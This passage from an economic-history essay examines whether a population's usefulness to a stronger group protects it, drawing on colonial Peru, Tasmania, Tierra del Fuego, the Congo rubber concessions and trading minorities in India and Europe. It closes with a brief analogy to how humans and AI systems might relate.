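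The people's labour thus protected their land for more than two centuries, but they lost their freedom to move. Spain gave farmland only to those who stayed in the village it had assigned to their ancestors. A man who fled lost his fields and risked severe punishment, but many fled anyway. In 1689 the ratio of men to women was 22% lower in drafted districts than in exempt ones, though the figure doesn't distinguish men who had died from those who had run away or were at the mines.

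To measure the lasting harm, Dell compares places just inside the boundary of the draft with places just outside it. She uses only a stretch in southern Peru where the two sides have similar altitudes and languages, and where Spanish inspectors had assessed them for similar tribute in 1572. The draft is therefore the most likely reason for any difference between them today. Households inside the boundary consumed about 25% less in 2001 than those outside. Stunted growth among children aged six to nine was also about 6 percentage points more common inside the boundary, in a region where 40% of children were stunted.

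The result for children is firmer than the result for consumption, because it rests on a census of schoolchildren's heights. The household survey covered few districts, and when Dell controls for location most flexibly, the consumption gap stays about the same size but could be due to chance.

These estimates leave out most of the harm of conquest. People on the exempt side were also Spanish subjects, and many were tied labourers on haciendas. Dell compares two kinds of subjection, and she argues that the estate owners, for all their faults, shielded their workers from the state and later got roads built. The comparison can't show how either group would have lived without the conquest.

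The protection of village land ended soon after the draft did. Spain abolished the *mita* in 1812, when the silver had run low. In 1821 newly independent Peru abolished communal landholding and gave villagers no enforceable titles. Later in the century, foreign trade raised the price of land. Aspiring landowners used a court procedure to claim "abandoned" fields that peasants were farming, or sent in cattle and armed men until the owners signed a bill of sale. Near the boundary, the share of rural people living on haciendas roughly doubled between 1845 and 1940. The expansion was especially violent in the old draft districts, where the Crown had once kept the estates out.

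### Tasmania

British colonists in Tasmania had little use for Aboriginal labour because they had convicts. Britain sent at least 73,500 to the island in the 50 years after founding the colony in 1803. Free settlers wanted grassland. The Aboriginal Tasmanians, or palawa, had burned the country for generations to keep it open for kangaroos and other game, which also made it ideal for sheep. *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)* (Byard and Maxwell-Stewart, 2024) describes how the Crown took these grasslands, granted them to settlers with money and supplied convicts to work them.

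The colony had about 200,000 sheep by 1823. The first merinos, a fine-wool breed, had arrived three years earlier, when 181 of 300 lambs survived the voyage from Sydney (Australian Bureau of Statistics, 1981). As in the Scottish Highlands, a sheep run needed only a few shepherds, but in the colony the landowner didn't have to hire them from the existing population.

The palawa fought back, and from the mid-1820s the two sides were at war. The governor proclaimed martial law in November 1828. Two years later, more than 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts swept the settled districts in a line and caught almost nobody. George Augustus Robinson, a missionary who travelled with a small Aboriginal party, had more success. Between 1830 and 1842 most of the survivors surrendered, and the government exiled them to offshore islands, eventually to Wybalenna, a settlement on Flinders Island.

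How many people the colony destroyed depends on how many lived there at first, which nobody knows.

| Basis of the estimate | Population before colonisation |
|---|---|
| Colonists writing before the removal | 2,000 to 20,000, often about 7,000 |
| Most writers in the century after it | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Counts of known bands, from the 1970s | 3,000 to 5,000 |
| Food that the land could supply | 2,800 to 9,500 |
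| Noel Butlin's adjustment of an early figure for lost births | 9,000 |

Estimates of the palawa population dropped once the people had gone, which may have had more to do with the colonists than with the palawa. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart favour the higher figures. They point out that some estimates based on food leave out shellfish and other seafood, and don't fully allow for the extra game that burning produced.

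The number of killings is just as uncertain. A historian quoted on the website So That We Remember estimates that about 1,000 Aboriginal people lived in eastern Tasmania when the war began and that colonists killed about 600 of them. Records exist for 260 of those deaths, which alone would be about a quarter of the population in eight years. Keith Windschuttle argued in 2002 that colonists had killed only about 120 and that disease explained most of the decline. His critics replied that men who shot Aboriginal people on remote sheep runs seldom wrote it down, which seems right.

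But violence in the war can't account for the whole collapse. If 9,000 people lived on the island in 1803, 600 killings would be less than 7% of the population. The higher the original population, the more of the loss must have come from disease, hunger, fewer births and killings outside the war. Tasmania seems to have escaped smallpox, which devastated Aboriginal people on the mainland. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart instead point to lung disease, a severe form of scabies and sexually transmitted infections that left women unable to have children. They also warn that disease wasn't always a separate cause, because people who have lost their hunting grounds eat badly and resist infection less well. Most deaths at Wybalenna, on Flinders Island, were from illness, but the exiles were there only because settlers had wanted their land. Just 47 of them were left when the government moved them back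 to the main island in 1847.

One group of newcomers, the sealers, did want Aboriginal labour. They had worked the islands of Bass Strait since the late 1790s, and they took Aboriginal women, many by force, to live with them, hunt seals and catch seabirds. The sealers probably spread the infections that reduced births elsewhere, but their children with the women formed communities that outlasted the removal. Miller writes in *Telling Places in Country* that today's Aboriginal Tasmanians descend mainly from these island families. The women's skills helped keep them and their children alive, but many of the women had no choice about whom they worked for.

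### The Selk'nam of Tierra del Fuego

For more than three centuries after European ships first passed Tierra del Fuego in 1520, hardly any outsiders wanted to live on its windy northern plains. The Selk'nam hunted guanacos, wild relatives of the llama, on those plains. They had little to sell and traded little. They kept their country because it was remote and seemed worthless to outsiders. There were perhaps 4,000 Selk'nam in 1880.

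Then prospectors found gold, and from 1885 ranchers found that sheep did well on the grass. Chile and Argentina handed out enormous tracts of land, and neither recognised that the Selk'nam owned any of it. Fences and flocks drove out the guanaco. Ranch employees shot Selk'nam who hunted sheep instead, and some ranchers paid a bounty for each person killed. The authorities and the ranchers shipped many of the others to a Catholic mission on Dawson Island, where tuberculosis and other diseases killed most of them. In 1919 the priest and anthropologist Martin Gusinde counted 279 Selk'nam.

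Historians disagree about how many Selk'nam were shot and how many died of infection. As in Tasmania, ranching caused some of the deaths from infection too, because it put people into the crowded missions where disease spread. The Bridges family, who had come as missionaries, offered a refuge on their ranch and hired Selk'nam men as shearers. Work and a friendly employer protected them from the bounty hunters, but not from measles, which killed many of them in the 1920s. Descendants survive, and Chile recognised the Selk'nam as a living people in 2023.

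The low value of their land to outsiders protected the Selk'nam for longer than the fur trade protected anyone in Canada. That yearly value, *v* in the earlier comparison between taking and trading, was close to zero, so even an easy conquest wouldn't have been worthwhile. But *v* depended on the price of wool and on what outsiders knew about the grass, and the Selk'nam controlled neither. When *v* rose, they had no legal title, allies or vote to protect them.

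### Alive but not free

The cases of Peru's mines and Bass Strait's sealers suggest that being useful protects people's lives better than it protects their freedom. An employer who needs workers next year has a reason to feed them this year, but also a reason to stop them from leaving. Tasmania's settlers didn't need the palawa, so they had no such reason to keep them alive.

The rubber companies of the Congo Free State are the best evidence against the idea that needing a population's labour protects it. They depended entirely on local workers and treated them so brutally that they helped to depopulate the country. The pneumatic tyre, invented around 1890, made rubber valuable, and in 1892 King Leopold II of Belgium, who personally owned the colony, gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect it in large parts of the north. Each man had to deliver about four kilograms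 of dried rubber every two weeks, which in one area took ten days out of every fourteen. Armed sentries held the families of men who fell short, and whipped or killed the men. With so many men in the forest, villages couldn't tend their fields, and people went hungry.

A company could profit from ruining the workers it depended on if the resource they harvested would soon run out. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a man working at a bearable pace brings in 10 a year indefinitely, while a man driven to exhaustion brings in 30 a year for five years and then dies. At a discount rate of 5%, the first is worth 200 to the company and the second about 130, so the bearable pace is more profitable. But if the rubber will run out in seven years, the first man is worth only about 58 and the second still about 130, so the company makes more by working men to death.

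The rubber came from a delicate vine that collectors easily damaged, and supplies were nearly exhausted by 1905. Plantations in Asia were also about to bring the price down. Abir's contract ran for 30 years and Anversoise's for 50, which should have encouraged patience, but the local European agents' pay depended on how much rubber they sent in. No one above the agents restrained them, whereas the Spanish Crown had to some extent restrained mine owners and landlords. Leopold ruled the state and was the majority shareholder in both companies. The companies left in 1906.

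Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* estimates the long-term damage with a method much like Dell's. Leopold's officials drew the concessions around river basins before they knew much about the interior, so villages just inside and just outside the boundaries had been similar beforehand. In surveys from 2007 and 2014, people inside had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling, in an area where the average was five. They were about 26% less wealthy, and women and children were shorter for their age. Lowes and Montero ran the same comparison at the edges of other Congolese river basins and mostly found smaller gaps, which makes it unlikely that the rivers are the cause. They couldn't measure how many people fled across the boundary during the rubber years.

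The companies had also jailed or killed village chiefs who resisted and replaced them with obedient men. Chiefs inside the old boundary are still about 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and they take responsibility for fewer public services. People there trust one another more and share more, perhaps because their grandparents had nobody else to rely on.

A comparison of living people leaves out those who died. Lowes and Montero cite an estimate that 10 million people, about half the population, died across the Congo between 1880 and 1920. There was no reliable census at the start, and other estimates are as low as about one million. All of the estimates include deaths from sleeping sickness and other diseases, which were spreading in central Africa and would have killed many people under any government. Hunger and forced labour made people more likely to die of these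 diseases. *After Red Rubber*, a study of the Aruwimi district, finds that company violence and military repression continued there between Belgium's takeover of the colony in 1908 and the First World War.

Usefulness can protect workers' lives, but the Congo shows that this protection depends on the employer expecting to need the same workers for a long time. Employers also lack that expectation when replacements are cheap. Spanish mining, along with European diseases, destroyed much of the Caribbean's native workforce, and colonists then brought in enslaved Africans. Sugar planters often found it cheaper to buy an adult than to raise a child, so they worked enslaved people with little regard for their survival.

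Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, which cut off the supply of captives from Africa. Planters in Jamaica now had a stronger reason to keep enslaved people alive, and some gave mothers lighter work and rewards for raising children. This didn't lead them to free anyone, and they fought abolition until Parliament passed it in 1833. By then the enslaved population had fallen from about 350,000 to 310,000, despite the planters' new interest in keeping people alive.

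## Minorities whose trades made them useful

Planters and rubber companies could force people to work for them. Merchants and moneylenders from ethnic minorities have often been in a stronger position, because their neighbours could rob or kill them but couldn't easily take over their business. Usefulness should therefore be most likely to protect these minorities. Some have lived in peace for centuries, but mobs have repeatedly attacked Chinese traders in Indonesia, South Asian shopkeepers in East Africa and Jewish lenders in Europe. Economists have compared hundreds of towns to find out why some trading minorities were attacked and others weren't.

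### Four conditions for peace

Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, models a town with a majority whose ties are all local and a minority with connections elsewhere. Each person can stay or leave, produce something to sell, or attack someone. Peace is most likely to last when four things are true:

- the groups are complementary, meaning that each supplies what the other lacks;
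- the majority can't cheaply copy or seize whatever makes the minority useful;
- the minority can leave and take its services with it;
- some of the gains from the minority's trade reach the majority.

The ability to leave endangers a minority that competes with its neighbours but protects one that supplies something they need and can't get elsewhere. If both groups sell the same things, an attacker gains the victim's goods and also frightens away a competitor. Members of the minority are then better targets than local rivals, who have nowhere else to go and will keep competing. If only the minority can supply something, its departure makes that thing scarce and everybody else pays more for it.

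The last condition matters most in a crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town could seize goods worth 50 from its foreign merchants, whose trade brings the townspeople 6 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, that trade is worth 120 to the townspeople, so they leave the merchants alone. In a famine people care much more about the present. If the discount rate rises to 20%, the same trade is worth only 30, and the townspeople gain more by seizing the goods. Now suppose that more merchants arrive and compete for business, so that their goods are worth only 25 and the townspeople gain 9 a year. Even during the famine, the trade is then worth 45, so the townspeople gain more by leaving the merchants alone.

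### The medieval ports of South Asia

Muslims dominated shipping across the Indian Ocean from about the eighth century to the seventeenth. The yearly pilgrimage to Mecca created the world's largest textile market, and only Muslims could enter the city. Hindu merchants could copy a Muslim trade route over land by dividing it into short stages, but they couldn't divide a sea voyage. Any Muslim, including a recent convert, could join the pilgrimage and trade along the way. Muslim merchants therefore competed with one another, and the Hindus who dealt with them got better prices.

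Even people with reason to be bitter valued this trade. In 1026 an Afghan army sacked the Hindu temple at Somnath, in Gujarat. In 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple granted some of its land to a Muslim trader from Hormuz, in the Persian Gulf, to settle in the neighboring port.

Jha tests whether this history still affected relations between Hindus and Muslims long after Muslims had lost their hold on the trade. He uses travellers' accounts, gazetteers and other records to identify 59 towns that had traded overseas before the eighteenth century without European involvement. He then counts Hindu-Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950, mostly from newspapers and official reports.

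| | Number of towns | Riots per town | Towns with at least one riot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval ports | 59 | 0.14 | 10% |
| Natural harbours that were not medieval ports | 53 | 0.93 | 17% |
| Towns that were not medieval ports | 476 | 1.12 | 42% |

The ports also differed from other towns in other ways, so Jha adjusts for distance from the coast, natural disasters, years of Muslim rule and similar factors when comparing 248 towns with complete records. The ports had about a fifth as many riots as otherwise similar towns and were about 25 percentage points less likely to have had any, even though they were poorer and more religiously mixed, which usually goes with more violence.

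Towns that were overseas ports in 1907 had no fewer riots than others, so seaports in general don't seem to make people tolerant. Continuing trade doesn't explain the old ports' peace well either, because 13 medieval ports that had silted up were about as peaceful as the other medieval ports. Towns where the Mughal emperors had minted coins, and where Hindus and Muslims had probably competed for the court's business, had about twice as many riots as similar towns.

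The comparison with other natural harbours is weaker than the table suggests. The average and spread that Jha reports for those 53 towns imply that one of them, probably Bombay, had about 40 of their 49 riots. The other 52 had about nine in total, compared with eight in the 59 medieval ports. His adjusted estimates still show a large gap between medieval ports and other coastal towns, but they rest on few riots. Muslim merchants may also have chosen towns that were already tolerant. To address this, Jha compares towns with and without a natural harbour on the medieval coastline, because a harbour should have attracted ships whatever the inhabitants were like. These estimates also suggest that medieval ports had fewer riots as a result of their trade, but most are too imprecise to settle the matter.

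### How peace outlasted the trade

European competition had ended Muslim dominance of the ocean by about 1700, so the original reason for peace was gone long before the riots in the table. Jha argues that people in the ports had by then developed customs and organisations that kept the two groups in different lines of work and spread the profits.

The Bohras, a Muslim trading community descended from Hindu converts in Gujarat, are his main example. Their religious leader has a say in which occupations they take up. One Bohra in Mombasa asked to switch from selling hardware to selling food, was told to stay in hardware, and did. The community also pays for clinics that outsiders use, and helps victims of disasters and riots whatever their religion. In many ports, Hindu custom also kept Hindus out of the Muslims' business, even if they could have learned it, because those who sailed overseas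 could lose their place in their caste.

Surat, a medieval port where many Bohras live, is less than 140 miles from Ahmadabad, which Muslim rulers founded as a capital. Both cities are about one-eighth Muslim. In Ahmadabad, Hindu and Muslim weavers had long worked for the same wealthy patrons, and each caste and religious group lived behind gates that it barred at night. More than 324 people died in Ahmadabad in the 2002 Gujarat riots, while Surat had a reputation as an "oasis of peace".

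Two cities are weak evidence, but a 2005 survey of 14,820 urban households found a similar contrast across India. In districts whose main town was a medieval port, Muslims made up about 18% of the urban population and nearly 40% of small traders. Muslims there were about as wealthy as their non-Muslim neighbours, and were 7 percentage points less likely than Muslims in other towns to report a lot of local conflict.

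The advantage shrank after Partition, the division of British India into India and Pakistan in 1947, which drove 17.9 million people from their homes. Between 1950 and 1995 the medieval ports had a little under half as many riots as similar towns, but most had at least one by the end of that period. Some towns may have been quiet because the minority had already fled, since places that lost more of their Muslims at Partition had fewer riots later. When Jha allows for these movements, the ports still had about three fewer riots than similar towns. The old customs made violence less likely, but several ports had their first riot after 1980, when politicians were making more use of religious divisions.

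### Jewish lenders during the Black Death

In medieval Europe, the Church restricted Christians from lending at interest, and Jews filled the gap. When plague killed about 40% of the population between 1347 and 1352, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells. *Negative shocks and mass persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2019) covers 124 towns that had a Jewish community and for which plague deaths could be estimated. Jews were killed or expelled in 58 of them.

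Jedwab and colleagues find that towns were less likely to persecute Jews where the plague killed a larger share of the population. Each additional percentage point of mortality reduced the chance of persecution by about 0.9 percentage points. By that estimate, the chance was 65% in a town that lost a fifth of its people and 29% in a town that lost three-fifths. They argue that trade and credit collapsed where the plague was worst, so the survivors needed Jewish lenders and merchants more.

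Part of the pattern arose because the towns the plague reached late had both fewer deaths and more time to hear the rumour about the wells. Allowing for the rumour's spread reduces the effect to between 0.5 and 0.7 points.

The effect is strongest where Jews lent money, as it should be if usefulness explains the rest. In those towns the chance of persecution fell by 1.4 percentage points for each percentage point of mortality, compared with 0.6 elsewhere. But the chance was much higher to begin with in towns with Jewish moneylenders. At 40% mortality, these towns were still an estimated 28 percentage points more likely to persecute Jews than other towns, and the estimated risks were equal only when three-quarters of the population died. Lending made Jews more valuable in an extreme catastrophe, but it seems to have put them at greater risk in most towns.

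Strasbourg's city council tried to protect the Jews, who were important to the local economy. Guild members saw the Jews as competitors, and artisans and nobles replaced the council with a new government, which destroyed the Jewish community almost at once. The chronicler Jakob Twinger von Königshofen later wrote that debtors got their bonds back and that money was the real reason for the killing. In Regensburg, where Jews lent to princes, clergy and merchants on a large scale, the community survived.

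Towns that persecuted Jews grew more slowly over the following centuries, and some, including Nuremberg, soon let Jews return. The killers could still have profited, because the gains went to debtors and rival lenders while the whole town shared the loss.

### When Christians could lend too

Two centuries later, the Reformation allowed Christians in Protestant regions to lend at interest and compete with Jewish lenders. *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict* (Becker and Pascali, 2019) follows more than a thousand German cities over 600 years. Before 1517, the Catholic ban on usury gave Jews an advantage in lending throughout Germany. They lost it in regions that became Protestant but kept it in Catholic ones. The paper compares how the two kinds of region changed, which removes the effect of any constant differences between them.

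Persecutions and anti-Jewish publications became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones. The change was larger in cities where Jews were already established as moneylenders, which fits competition better than religion alone. But Martin Luther wrote violent attacks on Jews late in his life, which might also explain the change, and debtors in those cities may have been readier to listen to him. The two explanations are therefore hard to separate completely.

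Spain's Jews may have lost their protection in a similar way. Many had converted to Christianity before 1492, some by force, and the converts kept their education. Jha suggests that Spanish rulers were more willing to expel the remaining Jews once they could get the same administrative skills from Christians.

### Pogroms in the Russian Empire

Violence can also break out when nobody new has entered the minority's trade. *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya, 2020) studies the Pale of Settlement, the western part of the Russian Empire to which the government confined most Jews. In 1897 Jews made up 11% of the Pale's population, 92% of its grain traders and 37% of its moneylenders. The government barred Jews from farming in most areas. The paper divides the Pale into 576 cells, each half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, and records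 whether each cell had a pogrom, or mob attack on Jews, in each year from 1800 to 1927.

In an average year, a cell had about a 0.5% chance of a pogrom. Waves of pogroms came when economic trouble coincided with political upheaval, such as the assassination of Tsar Alexander II in 1881 or the revolutions of 1905 and 1917. In politically calm times, bad harvests didn't raise the chance of a pogrom, and even the famine of 1891 set off no wave. During an upheaval, a local crop failure raised the chance by 2.9 percentage points and a jump in grain prices raised it by 3.8 points. When upheaval, crop failure and a price jump came together, the chance was close to zero where Jews had the smallest share of lending and grain trading, but 12.5% where they did all of it.

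Where Jews dominated other occupations, including trade in goods other than farm produce, the risk of mob violence was no higher. This counts against the common view that mobs simply blamed Jews for every misfortune. Grosfeld and colleagues think the violence began with debt. Lenders usually gave peasants more time after a bad harvest because they expected to do business with them for years, but political upheaval made that future business uncertain.

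Suppose, with invented numbers, that a peasant owes 20 after a crop failure and could raise 8 immediately by selling a horse. If the lender waits a year, the peasant will repay everything if he is still farming and nothing otherwise. A lender who thinks the peasant is 90% likely to still be farming expects 18 and waits. If war or revolution cuts that likelihood to 30%, the lender expects only 6 from waiting and demands the 8 now. The peasant then faces ruin and has little reason to protect a relationship that may be ending anyway.

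Jews didn't take up these trades at random, so local hostility might explain both their occupations and the pogroms. Grosfeld and colleagues test this with two measures of hostility: earlier anti-Jewish violence and the places where publishers had issued antisemitic books. After they control for the general occupational segregation between Jews and non-Jews, neither measure predicts where Jews lent money or traded grain. This makes hostility a less likely explanation, though the test can't rule out hostility that left no such record.

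Lenders and shippers could both be complementary to the majority, but a mob can gain by attacking a lender. People who kill or drive out a lender may never have to repay him, and this gain is largest when debts are hardest to pay. Killing a Muslim merchant could not give his attackers his contacts in Mecca.

### A partner that can copy any skill

In all these towns, the minority was at least as good as its neighbours at the work it sold, and was weaker only in numbers and force. A population that is worse at nearly everything has a harder time getting the protection that Jha describes.

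Comparative advantage would still give a less capable population something to sell, but this falls short of complementarity, in which each side supplies something the other can't. Hindu merchants couldn't reach the market at Mecca at any price, so they needed Muslim traders who could. A stronger party that hires people only because they cost slightly less than a copy of itself would lose only that saving if they disappeared.

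Jha considers skills a weak protection even among humans, because neighbours can eventually learn them. A partner that copies skills easily would remove the protection much sooner. But the Muslim merchants kept their advantage for nearly a thousand years because it depended on who could enter Mecca, which skill couldn't change. A weaker population would have a similar advantage if the stronger party insisted on human suppliers for certain purposes. Korinek and Suh, for example, think society might reserve the jobs of priests and judges for people. Such a preference could last a long time, but the weaker party couldn't enforce it. Others could also damage the advantage without sharing it. The Portuguese never gained entry to Mecca, but they hurt the Muslims' trade by blockading ports.

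People's knowledge and contacts are hard to seize, but their land and energy are not. Jha expects even minorities whose work complements the majority's to become targets when what they contribute is land or machines.

The ability to leave would help people only if they had somewhere to go and the stronger party would be worse off without them. Otherwise it could increase the danger to them. In Jha's model, the most tempting target is a competitor who will flee and not come back. A stronger party that wanted people's land would likewise have a reason to frighten them away.

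Sharing the gains would do little for a population with few gains to share. The condition addresses the danger that a small group will grow rich while its neighbours are poor and well armed. It could be more relevant to AI systems while they provide services that nobody else can match but people can still shut them down. The AIs would then resemble the Muslim merchants, and spreading the benefits of their work would make them safer.

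### Near-equals under a common ruler

Hindus and Muslims, or Christians and Jews, could learn each other's trades and use the same weapons. They also usually lived under a ruler who could punish either group. In the first two waves of pogroms, Russian authorities generally punished the attackers. After 1917, law enforcement collapsed, which made the violence worse. *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks* covers 1,366 persecutions in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800 and finds that unusually cold growing seasons raised the chance of persecution from about 2% to 3% or more. The effect was strongest where states were weak.

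Peace in the Indian ports didn't depend entirely on the state. Jha finds that a port with a century less of Muslim rule was about 8 percentage points less likely to have a riot later. He infers that Muslims who couldn't count on a friendly ruler had more reason to build good relations with their neighbours. This is the best evidence that trade can sustain peace without much help from the state, but it comes from towns where each side could seriously harm the other.

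Rulers could also endanger trading minorities. In Kenya and Indonesia, these minorities had reasons to pay politicians for protection, and Jha notes that this gave the politicians a motive to allow an occasional attack as a reminder of why the payments were needed. He contrasts these minorities with the Ismailis of East Africa, a Muslim trading community that avoided bribery and paid for services that everyone could use. But when Idi Amin expelled Uganda's Asians in 1972, most of the country's Ismailis had to leave too.

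Moving saved many people when local protection failed. The Bohras' leaders left Ahmadabad around 1657 to escape persecution, and over the next two and a half centuries they based themselves mostly in the old ports. Jews expelled from Spain settled, with official encouragement, in Ottoman cities such as Salonica. They brought trading links that local Muslims lacked, and enough of them arrived to compete with one another. The city was unusually tolerant of Jews for the next four centuries. In 1943 its German occupiers, who had no stake in that relationship, deported nearly all the remaining Jews, most of them to their deaths at Auschwitz.
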